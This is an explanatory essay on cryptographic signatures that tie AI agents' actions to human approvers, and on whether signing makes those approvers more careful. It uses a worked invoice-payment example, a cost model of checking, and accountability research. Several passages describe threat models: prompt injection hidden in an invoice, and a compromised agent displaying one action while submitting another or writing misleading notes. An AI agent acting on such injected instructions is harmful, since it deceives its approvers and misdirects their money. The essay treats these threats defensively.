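# Does Cryptographic Accountability for AI Actions Make the People Behind Them More Careful?

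## How a person signs for what an AI agent does

Cryptographic accountability for AI agents means tying what an AI system does to an authorization that a named person has digitally signed, and there are several proposals for doing this. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as paying a bill, sending an email or deleting a file, as well as answering questions. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When the principal is a company, an employee signs for it, and whether signing makes that employee more careful is an open question. A finance manager who must sign for an agent's payment may check it more closely. Or she may tap "approve" without reading, and later be held responsible for a payment she was never in a position to judge.

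Agents work through ordinary accounts and networks and leave much the same traces as people do, but different parties hold different traces. The proposals respond to this problem. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct what the attacking agent had done. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, separately found odd activity inside an evaluation it was running. The source became clear only when the two investigations connected, because Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to step in. Human attackers create the same difficulty, but agents make it more pressing because they act at machine speed across many outside systems and can do harm that no operator intended.

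An action can be traced to the person who approved it even if that person never checked it and will never have to answer for it. Traceability is the ability to show afterwards which person's key or account approved an action. Accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. Care means checking well, such as by comparing the account number with last month's or noticing that a supplier has billed twice for one job. A clerk who approves four hundred payments a day under her own name without checking them is traceable but careless. Another clerk may check every line, but if the whole office shares her login, nobody can show afterwards that she was the one who did it.

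### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, which several of the schemes below use, returns 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one digit of the text gives a very different one. SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same hash, so a hash can stand in for the text.

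A digital signature is a code computed from a text with a secret key, which anyone can check with the matching public key. In symbols, for a text *m*:

- *h* = Hash(*m*)
- *s* = Sign(secret key, *h*)
- Verify(public key, *h*, *s*) = yes or no

The answer is "yes" only if *s* was made with the secret key and *h* has not changed since. The security claim is that someone without the secret key cannot feasibly produce an *s* that passes the check for a text that was never signed with that key.

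With a pair of keys, one secret and one public, an outsider can check a signature without being able to forge one. Some audit logs instead protect their entries with a single shared secret, so only someone who holds the secret can check the log, and anyone who holds it can also rewrite the log.

An electronic signature is a looser thing: any electronic mark of assent, such as a typed name or a ticked box, with or without cryptography. Most office approvals today are of this sort. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, describes the usual one as a click in a workflow tool, "recorded in a mutable application database" under the control of whoever runs the tool. An auditor who wants to know who approved a payment has to trust that operator. A digital signature removes some of this dependence, and its advocates speak of non-repudiation, meaning evidence meant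 to stop a signer from credibly denying the signature. (How much legal weight such evidence carries is a separate matter.)

### From tracing agents to signing for them

An early proposal for tracing agents to people appeared in OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which suggested giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about the user it acts for. Identification would stay optional in many settings to limit surveillance, but a bank or tool provider could require it before a high-stakes interaction. The paper also recommended that users approve certain actions in advance, such as large, irreversible financial transactions.

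*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) connected agent identifiers to logs that investigators could use after an incident. Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving IDs to single instances of a system, such as one chat session, much as an airline can identify a particular Boeing 747. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, described authenticating a legal person and then linking that person to an agent or its actions, which they called "identity binding" and compared to number plates on cars. The identity need not be public, and the linked person need not carry all the responsibility. Managers who review the agent's work and the firm that employs them all might share it.

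An identifier of this kind shows whose agent it is but not what the owner allowed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that also covers permissions. It lets a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the permissions the action needs. The scheme builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind the familiar screen where a person lets an app read their calendar.

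Since 2025, several designs have used signed authorizations, which are digitally signed statements by a principal that an agent may take one action or a class of actions. Google announced the best known, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* covers both purchases that a user approves on the spot and purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, starts with a signed human authorization and adds a signed entry each time one agent hands work to another. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) has the user sign the agent's permitted scope before the agent starts. Schrock's design has an approver sign one exact action.

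Nelson's and Schrock's texts, and a version of Dalugoda's, are Internet-Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. An Internet-Draft is not an adopted standard. It lasts at most six months, and the IETF asks readers to cite it only as "work in progress". Nelson's May 2026 version expired on 22 November 2026, and Schrock's July version runs until 7 January 2027. Standards for payments are also unfinished. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards, is still standardizing AP2. Its chief executive argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry has yet to establish those open standards. EMVCo, the technical body for payment cards, has published its own draft framework for comment.

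Some authors also have a commercial interest in their protocols. Nelson's draft names a firm, Authproof, and links to a hosted service that implements the protocol. Schrock writes from EMILIA Protocol, Inc. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) presents another protocol, which runs on ChainIT's products, and its five authors are all ChainIT executives. These interests don't count against the cryptography, which anyone can check, but they are a reason to read the designers' remarks about how people will behave as hopes. There is also little real-world use to test those hopes against. Dalugoda cites a 2025 index of 30 deployed agent systems in which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

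### One invoice, signed for in two ways

Suppose a small joinery firm has an agent that reads and pays incoming invoices. Anna Reid, the finance manager, signs for what the agent does. Marsh Timber, a regular supplier, sends an invoice for £4,800.

Reid could have covered this payment in advance with a standing mandate, a signed authorization given once for many later actions within stated limits. Or she could sign for this payment alone. This is per-action approval, in which a person decides on each action separately before it runs. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, their survey of research on agent permissions. They call the first a grant and use "approval" only for an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant.

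Take the standing mandate first. AP2 is a protocol for shopping, but its method carries over to an invoice without much change. The agent begins by drafting the text it wants Reid to sign:

```
may pay:         Marsh Timber, Lowe Fixings (and ten more suppliers)
each payment:    up to 5,000.00 GBP
valid until:     31 March 2027
agent's key:     the agent's own public key
```

1. **Display.** The text appears on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, an interface made of ordinary deterministic code with no language model anywhere in it. The agent does not draw this screen, because an agent under an attacker's influence could display one text and submit another.
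2. **Signature.** Reid reads the limits and confirms with a fingerprint. The software then signs the mandate and hands it to the agent. She goes back to other work.
3. **Use.** Ten days later the timber invoice arrives. The agent writes a payment order for £4,800 and signs it with its own key. The order includes a hash of the mandate, so that nobody can pair it with a different one.
4. **Verification.** The payment provider checks the signature on the mandate, checks that the agent's key is the one the mandate lists, and then compares: Marsh Timber is on the list, 4,800 is less than 5,000, and the date is before 31 March. The money goes out and the provider returns a signed receipt.

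AP2 calls the mandate "open" when Reid signs it and the final payment order "closed". (Earlier AP2 documentation spoke of an Intent Mandate and a Cart Mandate.)

No human looked at the invoice, so any protection the firm had came from the limits. AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as the invoice itself. They therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on the constraints to limit the damage. Those constraints restrict only what they specify. A cap of £5,000 on each payment does not cap the total, so AP2 has a separate budget constraint. Blackburn and colleagues point out that two simultaneous requests can each read the same remaining balance and together exceed a limit, so their design reserves the money before it authorizes anything.

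The other two mandate schemes would add different things to Reid's file. Under Nelson's scheme, she would also sign a hash of the instructions that the software's operator gives the agent, and a public log would record her receipt before the agent took its first step. If the operator changed the instructions afterwards, they would no longer match the hash. Under Dalugoda's scheme, HDP, a reader could follow the job from Reid to a planning agent to a payment agent. Dalugoda describes HDP as "the record, not the enforcement", and it does not compare the payment with the scope she signed.

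Now suppose that the firm requires a signature on this particular payment. Schrock's draft sets out the procedure in the most detail. The agent proposes the payment as a structured record, and software puts the record into a canonical form, with a fixed order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes and hence the same hash. That hash then goes into a second record, and the second record is what Reid signs:

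```
action hash:     hash of {pay Marsh Timber, account ending 4471,
                 4,800.00 GBP, invoice 2093}
policy hash:     hash of {supplier payments policy, version 12}
proposed by:     payments agent
approver:        A. Reid
nonce:           a random number, good for one use
expires:         15 minutes after issue
```

1. **Display and signature.** Reid sees the payment in readable words. A fingerprint or PIN unlocks a secret key that never leaves her phone or security key, and the device signs the hash of the second record. If she refuses, she signs the refusal in the same way.
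2. **Verification.** The payment system recomputes the hash of the payment it is about to make and compares it with the one she signed. It looks up her public key in the company's directory and checks the signature, the expiry time, and that the proposer and the approver are different parties.
3. **Single use.** The system marks the nonce as spent and pays. If the agent presents the same approval again, the system rejects it. If someone changes £4,800 to £48,000, or alters one digit of the account number, the hash changes and the signature no longer fits.
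4. **Receipt.** The payment, the signature and the spent nonce go into a log, together with a short mathematical proof that the entry belongs there. An auditor can check all of it years later, offline, without asking the operator for anything.

This order of events applies to the strongest version, in which the payment system blocks any action that lacks a valid approval. Schrock also allows a weaker version, in which the action runs even without one and the receipts exist only for audit. Schrock requires each deployment to declare which version it runs.

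Schrock would probably not want Reid to sign for this invoice, because the draft reserves signatures for rare, high-risk actions, such as a wire transfer of $2.4 million. Blackburn and colleagues combine the two methods. The agent acts alone within its grant, but a person must approve the exact transaction biometrically if it involves a new payee, a changed destination account, a larger sum or an irreversible payment method. Under that rule, the agent would pay Marsh Timber's usual invoice without asking Reid, but the same invoice with a new bank account number would go to her phone for approval. Checking it carefully could save £4,800, because a request to change a supplier's account details is a common form of payment fraud.

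### What a valid signature leaves open

When every check passes, an auditor knows that a certain key signed a certain text, that the text has not changed since, and that nobody used the approval twice. This is much more than a row in an editable database would show, but it doesn't show that Anna Reid considered the payment and thought it right.

Someone other than the named person may have held the key. Schrock states that a receipt ties a signature to an identifier, and that the company's directory of keys ties the identifier to a person. An operator who controls that directory cannot forge Reid's signature but can enroll a key of its own under her name, so the draft says the organisation should hold the directory key. In other schemes, an intermediary signs. In one of AP2's two trust models, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the user has consented on its interface.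 A merchant who verifies that signature learns that the provider vouches for the user's consent. The first version of HDP uses the issuer's key for every signature in the chain. People also lend each other passwords and PINs, as hospital staff have long done.

*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) describes a system that tries to solve the problem that someone other than the holder can use a key. It combines fresh data from the user's face with the agent's identity and the limits of its task, so that an auditor can recover the agent's details only if the face matches one on file. In its best test, the system accepted no false matches and rejected about 4 percent of genuine ones. Even a perfect match would establish only that Reid's face was in front of the camera, and she might not have been reading.

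The approver may also have seen a different text from the one her device signed. She then believes that the hash stands for one action when it stands for another, which Schrock calls the gravest risk in the protocol. Blackburn and colleagues give an everyday example, in which two people approve a batch of payments as required, but the screen they see does not match the file the firm later sends to the bank. Schrock's first remedy is to require the signing software to build the display from the exact bytes it hashes. For high-value payments, the signature must also cover the display template. Above a higher threshold, the amount and the payee must also appear on a second screen that the operator did not build.

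Schrock's further claim that the receipt makes any mismatch between display and execution provable afterwards seems too strong. The receipt preserves the text Reid signed, so comparing it with the payment that went out will expose any difference between the two. But it does not record what her screen showed. If a tampered display showed her Marsh Timber's usual account while her device signed for a thief's, the receipt would match the payment, and it would be her word against a valid signature. The AP2 documentation goes further than Schrock, treating the mandates, once all checks pass, as "evidence as to what the user, and each role saw". That holds only if the trusted surface accurately showed the user what was being signed.

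No step in any of these schemes tests the signer's understanding or judgment. In Nelson's signing procedure, the operator presents the instructions and limits, the user reviews them and signs, and the receipt goes to the log. The review is the most important stage for judging whether signing makes people more careful, but a receipt from a user who skipped it looks the same as one from a user who spent an hour on it. A signature also verifies if the user gave it under threat, or if it approves payment of a genuine invoice, to the right account, for timber that never arrived.

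### More care, or a rubber stamp

The proposals mostly promise evidence after the fact. South and colleagues offer "clear chains of accountability", and AP2 offers a "cryptographic audit trail" for disputes. Nelson wants to solve what the draft calls the repudiation problem, in which an agent oversteps and there is no independent record of what the user had allowed. Dalugoda wants auditors to be able to establish who approved what, and when. A scheme can do all of this without changing how anyone behaves when they sign.

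There are fewer claims about conduct. OpenAI writes that when nobody can prevent a harm directly, a good chance of tracing it to the user may still "deter harm". Chan and colleagues write that attribution can "help to establish trust, and also disincentivize misuse". Schrock says that a named and signed record "raises the cost of insider fraud". These passages are about deliberate wrongdoing. OpenAI's example is a criminal who uses an agent to scam a stranger. Such a person weighs the chance of getting caught, which better tracing raises. Reid is an honest manager whose likely failure is not looking, and a measure that deters a swindler need not make her read more closely. OpenAI comes closest to a claim about care when it suggests that developers, deployers and users may build stronger controls if they know they will answer for an agent's harms, even after losing control of it, though this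 concerns how organisations invest more than how a person reads a screen.

Still, the hopeful expectation is a reasonable one, and it goes roughly like this. Reid knows that the receipt will carry her name and the exact account number. She will not be able to say later that the system changed it, or that a colleague clicked. She expects that if the money goes astray someone will ask her why she approved it, so she takes out last month's invoice, compares the two numbers and rings the supplier. Written out, the expectation is a chain of five links:

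signature → traceability → expected consequence → attention → better decision

Each arrow marks a step that can fail. The signature may not identify the person, for the reasons above, or it may identify her no better than existing records do. Reid already logs in to the firm's bank under her own name, and Chan and colleagues observe that services requiring a login can by default attribute an agent's actions to the user. In that case, cryptography changes who can check the record and how much they must trust the operator. Reid may not notice the change, because the same fingerprint prompt can produce a digital signature or simply record her approval in a database. Any effect on her has to come from what she believes about the signature. For the same reason, evidence about ordinary sign-offs and electronic signatures is somewhat relevant to cryptographic ones.

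Traceability makes the person who signs expect consequences only if she thinks someone will check the receipts. If people check them only when a payment goes wrong, and payments seldom do, she has little reason to expect any. If her manager and the firm share the responsibility, she would also bear less of any consequence. Even if she does expect consequences, she may not review requests more carefully. She could instead refuse everything unfamiliar, or ask for a standing mandate so broad that she never has to decide again.

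Finally, paying attention improves a decision only if the screen shows useful information. OpenAI says a key challenge for approvals is giving the user enough context to understand what the action implies. Several of the schemes try to supply that context. Schrock lets the agent attach its reason for asking, such as an unusually large amount or a new counterparty, along with a note of up to 280 characters. Nelson has the agent rehearse its task in a closed test environment first, so that the user signs a plain summary of what it tried to reach. These features could improve Reid's decision whether or not she fears the consequences, so a trial that found better decisions under such a scheme would have to separate the effect of better information from the effect of fear. The features can also mislead the user. Schrock warns that an attacker who has taken over the agent can write the note, and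 requires the signing software to label it as an unverified claim.

The opposite expectation is that Reid will rubber-stamp the payments, approving them routinely without examining them. The agent has prepared three hundred payments, all correct, and forty more are in the queue. Automation bias is then likely to set in, which is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to rely on its silence, without checking other information. If the agent has not flagged the new account number, she assumes there was nothing to flag. In the same paper that proposed tracing agents to their users, OpenAI notes that people who must approve many decisions have to approve each one quickly, and asks how to keep their reviews from becoming a "rubber stamp". Schrock calls rubber-stamping "the empirical failure mode of every human-in-the-loop control under volume", and concedes that the protocol's guarantees are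 "only as strong as the attention of the human" who signs.

On this view, the signature itself does harm. Reid still has the same screen and the same few seconds, but now there is durable proof that she said yes. OpenAI's paper acknowledges in a footnote that a human in the loop may serve purposes other than making the system more reliable, and its first example is assigning liability.

The two expectations can both be right. A manager who signs twice a month for large transfers to new payees is in a different position from one who signs forty times in a morning, and Schrock's restriction to rare, high-risk actions relies on that difference. A firm can test whether the restriction works. Schrock advises firms to record how long approvers take to sign, since times near the physical minimum suggest approval without review, and how often they refuse, since approval may be a formality if they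 never do. The most direct test suggested is a drill, held with the approvers' prior consent, in which the firm deliberately displays a payment that differs from the one being signed and counts how many people notice.

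## What theory predicts about when accountability makes people careful

Anna Reid loses a little time whenever she reads a payment request, and she risks blame whenever she approves one unread. A simple model compares the two costs. Let

- *e* be the chance that the request contains an error,
- *d* the chance that she catches the error if she reads,
- *q* the chance that someone later traces a missed error to her,
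- *S* the sanction she would then suffer, in money or its equivalent, and
- *c* the cost of reading, in the same units.

If she approves without reading, her expected loss is *e* × *q* × *S*. If she reads, she pays *c*, and her expected sanction falls to *e* × (1 − *d*) × *q* × *S*, since she will still miss some errors. Reading therefore pays when

*e* × *d* × *q* × *S* > *c*

The left side is the benefit of reading. Suppose that she catches 60 percent of errors (*d* = 0.6), that the sanction is worth $5,000 to her, and that reading costs her $2, or a couple of minutes. These figures are only illustrative. The benefit of reading one request is then:

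| Error rate | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $3.00 | $27.00 |
| 1 in 200 | $1.50 | $13.50 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $0.06 | $0.54 |

A signature raises *q*. When the agent errs once in 200 requests, raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the benefit of reading from $1.50 to $13.50, so Reid starts to read. At one error in 100, she would read even without the signature. At one in 5,000, the benefit is only 54 cents with the signature, so she still doesn't read. With these numbers, the signature changes her behaviour only if the error rate is between about 1 in 1,350 and 1 in 150. If *q* is already 0.9 because she logs in to the bank under her own name, the signature has no effect.

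She therefore has less reason to check an agent that makes fewer errors. At one error in 5,000, the sanction would have to exceed about $18,500 for reading to be worth it to her. Drills that plant false payments in the queue counter this by raising *e*.

### Adding more signers

Now suppose that *k* other people check the same payment, each independently and with the same chance of catching an error. Reid's reading makes a difference only if all of them miss it, which happens with probability (1 − *d*) to the power *k*. The benefit to her becomes

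*e* × *d* × (1 − *d*)^*k* × *q* × *S*

With an error rate of one in 200 and *q* = 0.9, her $13.50 falls to $5.40 with one other checker, $2.16 with two and $0.86 with three, at which point she stops reading.

That calculation assumes the other signers read, but they can reason the same way. With three signers, reading is still worthwhile for each of them, and 6.4 percent of errors get past all three. With four, it can't be worthwhile for everyone. If they have no way to agree on who may skip reading, the model has an equilibrium in which each reads about 78 percent of the time, and 7.8 percent of errors get through. With ten signers the figure is about 12 percent, so adding a signer past a certain point makes the check slightly worse.

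The formula also assumes that reviewers catch errors independently, which is generous because people who look at the same screen tend to miss the same things. If Reid can catch an error, the others have probably caught it already, so her own reading is worth even less to her than the formula suggests. The usual argument for requiring two signatures on large payments depends on both people reading what they sign.

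### Observability and liability

Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) that when an employer sees results but not effort, any extra signal about a worker's effort can improve their contract. A signature is a weak signal, since it looks the same whether or not the signer read the request. A record that Reid opened the invoice and looked up last month's account number would be more informative. If the firm could see whether she had read the request, and punished her only when she had not, reading would reduce her expected sanction by the full $22.50 instead of by $13.50.

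The law can make people pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were (strict liability), or only for harm they cause by taking less than due care (negligence). Steven Shavell compared such rules in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on his work to argue that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply, and that a party that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention. It argues that current rules do badly on both points because they hold the supervisor who approves the last step liable, but not the designer of the memory or retrieval component that caused the error.

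To put that case in the reading model, suppose the error lies where Reid can hardly see it, so that *d* is 0.05. With one error in every 200 requests and *q* = 0.9, the benefit of reading is about $1.13, less than the cost. She therefore approves requests without reading them and still faces an expected sanction of $22.50 on each one. The signature has then moved blame to her without making anyone more careful. A large enough sanction would get her to read, but she would still miss 19 errors in 20.

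Sanctions are also limited by what a person has to lose. Shavell pointed out in 1986 that a person who cannot pay for the full harm has too little reason to prevent it. An employee who approves a $2.4 million transfer can lose her job and her savings, but the firm can lose much more. She will therefore check less than the firm wants, even if she is sure that someone will trace a mistake to her.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict more fully. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and leave the output unchecked, or give it to the system and verify the output. The formula for the gain from verifying multiplies the AI's error rate by the chance of detection and the worker's stake, much as above, but also subtracts the work of redoing the task when an error turns up. Even without laziness or automation bias, a small change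 in a worker's speed or skill at verifying can abruptly switch the best choice, for instance from doing the work by hand to handing it over unchecked. A more capable AI can likewise lead workers who are poor at verifying to hand over so much that the institution ends up worse off than it was without AI.

Huang and colleagues fitted their model to one clinician's diagnoses in 38 patient cases and inferred that the clinician detected about 9 percent of the AI's errors. This estimate comes from one person and uses a strict definition of error, so it doesn't generalize to other approvals. But if Reid's *d* were that low, her $13.50 would fall to about $2.09, barely enough to make reading worthwhile.

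*q* depends on whether anyone looks at the receipts. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to pay for an inspection. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a known "paradox of penalties" in these games. A larger penalty lowers the equilibrium rate of inspection but doesn't change the rate of compliance, which depends only on the inspector's costs and gains. In laboratory experiments, people inspected less when penalties were higher, although offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. A firm with everyone's signature on file and severe penalties might likewise stop sampling payments, which would lower *q*.

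Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of automating work to keep falling and checking to stay expensive because human time is limited. It then becomes rational for each firm to deploy unverified agents, even though some of the harm falls on others. Among other measures, they propose cryptographic provenance together with liability rules that make firms bear rare, large losses. In the reading model, the provenance would raise *q* and the liability would raise *S*. Neither would lower *c*, so they also propose better monitoring tools and better training for people.

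### A formal model of penalties for failed oversight

Firms, like their employees, face penalties. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models how large a penalty courts would enforce against a provider whose promised human oversight fails. The EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to override it, but a client cannot see whether they can. A provider can make its promise credible by agreeing to pay if the work fails. If the client can prove only half of all failures, that payment must be at least twice the value of the work to fully compensate the client on average. As with *q* and *S*, a lower chance of proof calls for a larger sanction.

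The model has three main assumptions:

1. If a court recognises the upkeep of human oversight as a legitimate interest, it enforces the agreed penalty in full, up to the largest multiple of the loss that the law allows. Otherwise it awards only compensation.
2. A court recognises that interest only if the penalty that the market expects is large enough to separate providers who maintain real oversight from those who merely promise it.
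3. Cases differ in how large a penalty this separation takes.

Together they make expectations self-fulfilling. If everyone expects courts to award only compensation, no promise can prove anything, so the courts find no interest to protect and award only compensation. In Bauer's calibration for England, expected penalties above 1.77 times the loss rise to four times the loss, and expected penalties below that threshold fall to the loss itself. If insurers withdraw cover and providers can no longer pay 1.77 times the loss, penalties fall to compensation alone. If the withdrawal lasts long enough, penalties stay there after the cover returns.

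Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calibrated these figures from legal sources rather than estimating them from data. He knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. The model also doesn't include an individual reviewer who decides whether to read. It applies to Reid only indirectly, because a firm that expects to pay little when oversight fails has little reason to give her time for it.

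### What the reading model leaves out

Reid may read because she takes pride in her work, even when she expects no sanction. She may also read or skip reading out of habit, and keep doing so long after the error rate has changed. Over a morning, fatigue makes reading take more effort and lowers her chance of catching anything. She also doesn't know *e* or *q*, so she acts on guesses.

She can also refuse without reading, so better tracing can lead to more refusals and no more reading. At one error in 200 and *q* = 0.9, approving unread costs her $22.50 in expected sanctions. Reading costs her $11, made up of $2 for the reading and $9 in expected sanctions for the errors she would still miss. Refusing without reading is therefore her cheapest option if a refusal costs her less than $11 in complaints and delay. At *q* = 0.1, a refusal would have to cost her less than $2.50.

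In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers imagine three intelligence analysts who are equally good at telling signs of nuclear proliferation from noise but differ in how readily they raise an alarm. One raises many false alarms to avoid missing a single case. If analysts are already about as accurate as the evidence allows, more pressure will probably change only how readily they raise an alarm. A firm that counts the frauds its payment approvers stop, but not the legitimate payments they hold up, could mistake more frequent blocking for better judgment.

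### When accountability improves thinking

Psychologists have instead asked whether people who expect to justify a decision think about it differently. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and found that accountability can weaken a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Accountability is most likely to produce effortful, self-critical thinking if people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know and that cares more about how they decided than about how things turned out. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock summed up the general finding in an interview with Beck for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*: "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects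 on judgment and choice."

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) show why timing and audience matter in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people for their views on capital punishment and three other disputed policies. Some answered confidentially under a code number. Others expected to defend their views to another participant. The experimenters described this person as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and half afterwards.

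People who knew the other person's politics shifted their stated views towards them, which took little thought. People who did not know, and who had not yet taken a position, thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already committed to a position focused on justifying it, and accountability strengthened that tendency. The experimenters also had the accountable participants sign their names to increase their sense of accountability. Because these participants also expected a recorded conversation, we cannot tell from the experiment how much signing contributed.

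Reid could plausibly react in all three ways. If she knows what her questioner wants, she can approve a payment to please an operations director who wants suppliers paid today, or refuse it to please an auditor who dislikes anything unusual. She has to look for the weak points herself only if she can't guess what the questioner will object to. Once she has signed a standing mandate, she may respond to a doubtful payment under it by defending the mandate when she ought to narrow it.

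Accountability can have the same effect on professionals. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. It found that accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. The meeting resembles office approvals more than a student's essay on the death penalty does, but the participants were not approving a machine's work.

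### Answering for the process or for the result

Reid can be held accountable for the outcome, which is whether the money reached the right account, or for the process, which is whether she compared the account numbers and rang the supplier. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that process accountability did better in most laboratory studies. People searched more thoroughly for information, judged probabilities better and were less inclined to keep putting money into failing investments. One proposed explanation is that outcome accountability causes stress without giving people guidance on what to do, whereas people under process accountability know they are safe if they follow a defensible procedure.

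Rare errors are another reason to judge reviewers by their process rather than by outcomes, because outcomes often won't distinguish a careless reviewer from a careful one. If an agent errs once in 5,000 requests, someone who approves 1,000 of them unread has about an 82 percent chance of passing no error.

Process accountability can also fail, by turning into ritual. Patil and colleagues point out that most laboratory studies left people unsure what their evaluators counted as a good procedure, so they had to think broadly. A company, however, usually publishes a checklist, so its staff know what the audience wants to see and can conform by ticking the boxes, even if the checklist is poor. The experimenters may also have treated the process groups with more respect, since they interviewed them about their reasoning, while some outcome groups met nobody and only received bonuses for good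 results.

The largest challenge to the laboratory findings comes from Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. They followed 1,850 people through a ten-month forecasting tournament with 137 questions on world events, and randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy (outcome accountability), their method (process accountability) or both (mixed). They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2. The outcome group's averaged forecasts were the most accurate, scoring 0.277, compared with 0.297 for the mixed group and 0.330 for the process group. But process accountability produced explanations that were more useful to other forecasters.

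Chang and colleagues also report a much worse score, 0.411, for people who were not held accountable. They did not randomly assign that group from the same pool, so this comparison is weaker evidence that accountability itself improves judgment.

The tournament's conditions favoured outcome accountability more than payment approval does. Nobody knows a sure procedure for predicting wars and elections, and the outcome group could learn from the accuracy scores they received about three times a month. Reid can check a changed bank account by ringing the supplier on a number already on file, and she might wait years for an error she could learn from. Process accountability therefore looks better for routine approvals with a reliable check. The case for outcome accountability is stronger when an agent does something new and the approver has to work out what to look for.

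Most of this research also studied people unlike Reid. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments, found many desirable effects but cautions that they do not always carry over to public organisations. About four-fifths of the studies took place in laboratories and nearly three-quarters used students. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* partly fills that gap with an experiment on professional regulators who judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Those who expected to explain themselves took longer, remembered the facts better and did not give undue weight to what they had read last. This supports the idea that people pay more attention when they expect consequences. However, the regulators judged the case themselves, rather than deciding whether to accept a machine's recommendation.

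### Which conditions a signature supplies

Per-action approval comes closest to meeting the condition on timing, because Reid can know before she decides that the receipt will carry her name. This helps only if she also expects someone to ask about her decision. A standing mandate meets the condition less well, because she signs it before the invoices exist, and by the time anyone asks questions she already has a decision to defend.

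A signature doesn't hide the audience's views from Reid. Whether she knows them depends on who will question her and what they have told her they want. A signature also doesn't shift her attention to process, because the receipt doesn't record how she checked. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Substantive review requires clear criteria, information about uncertainty, a reviewer with enough time and expertise, and an institution willing to accept the consequences when she overrides the system.

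A firm could supply much of the missing incentive to read by questioning approvers about a random sample of payments, including ones that went well. Suppose it picks one approval in 100, the reviewer can tell whether Reid read the request, and being caught not reading costs her the equivalent of $500. Reading then saves her an expected $5 per request, more than the $2 it costs. The $5 saving does not depend on how often the agent errs.

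## Experiments on accountability for decisions made with automated aids

Several researchers have directly tested whether people check a machine's work more closely when they expect someone to question them about it. The early tests used flight simulators in which an automated aid monitored the instruments and gave participants instructions.

### How often people go along with a faulty aid

In *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka measured the size of the problem with 80 students at a desktop simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and which button to press. The experimenter warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions,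 but that the map and gauges were always right.

The eight short flights included 100 events, and the aid failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without one missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a direction that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these wrong directions on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

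Anna Reid could make both mistakes. She could overlook a changed account number that the agent has not flagged, or approve a payment that last month's invoice would have shown to be wrong. As the students did, she has a reliable second source she can check in moments, but she is not steering an aircraft at the same time, and a payment request waits until she answers it.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. A firm that measured only overall accuracy would see an improvement and could miss the new kind of error that came with the aid.

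Students who later agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility also made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for wrong directions. This is one reason to think giving responsibility back to people might reduce errors.

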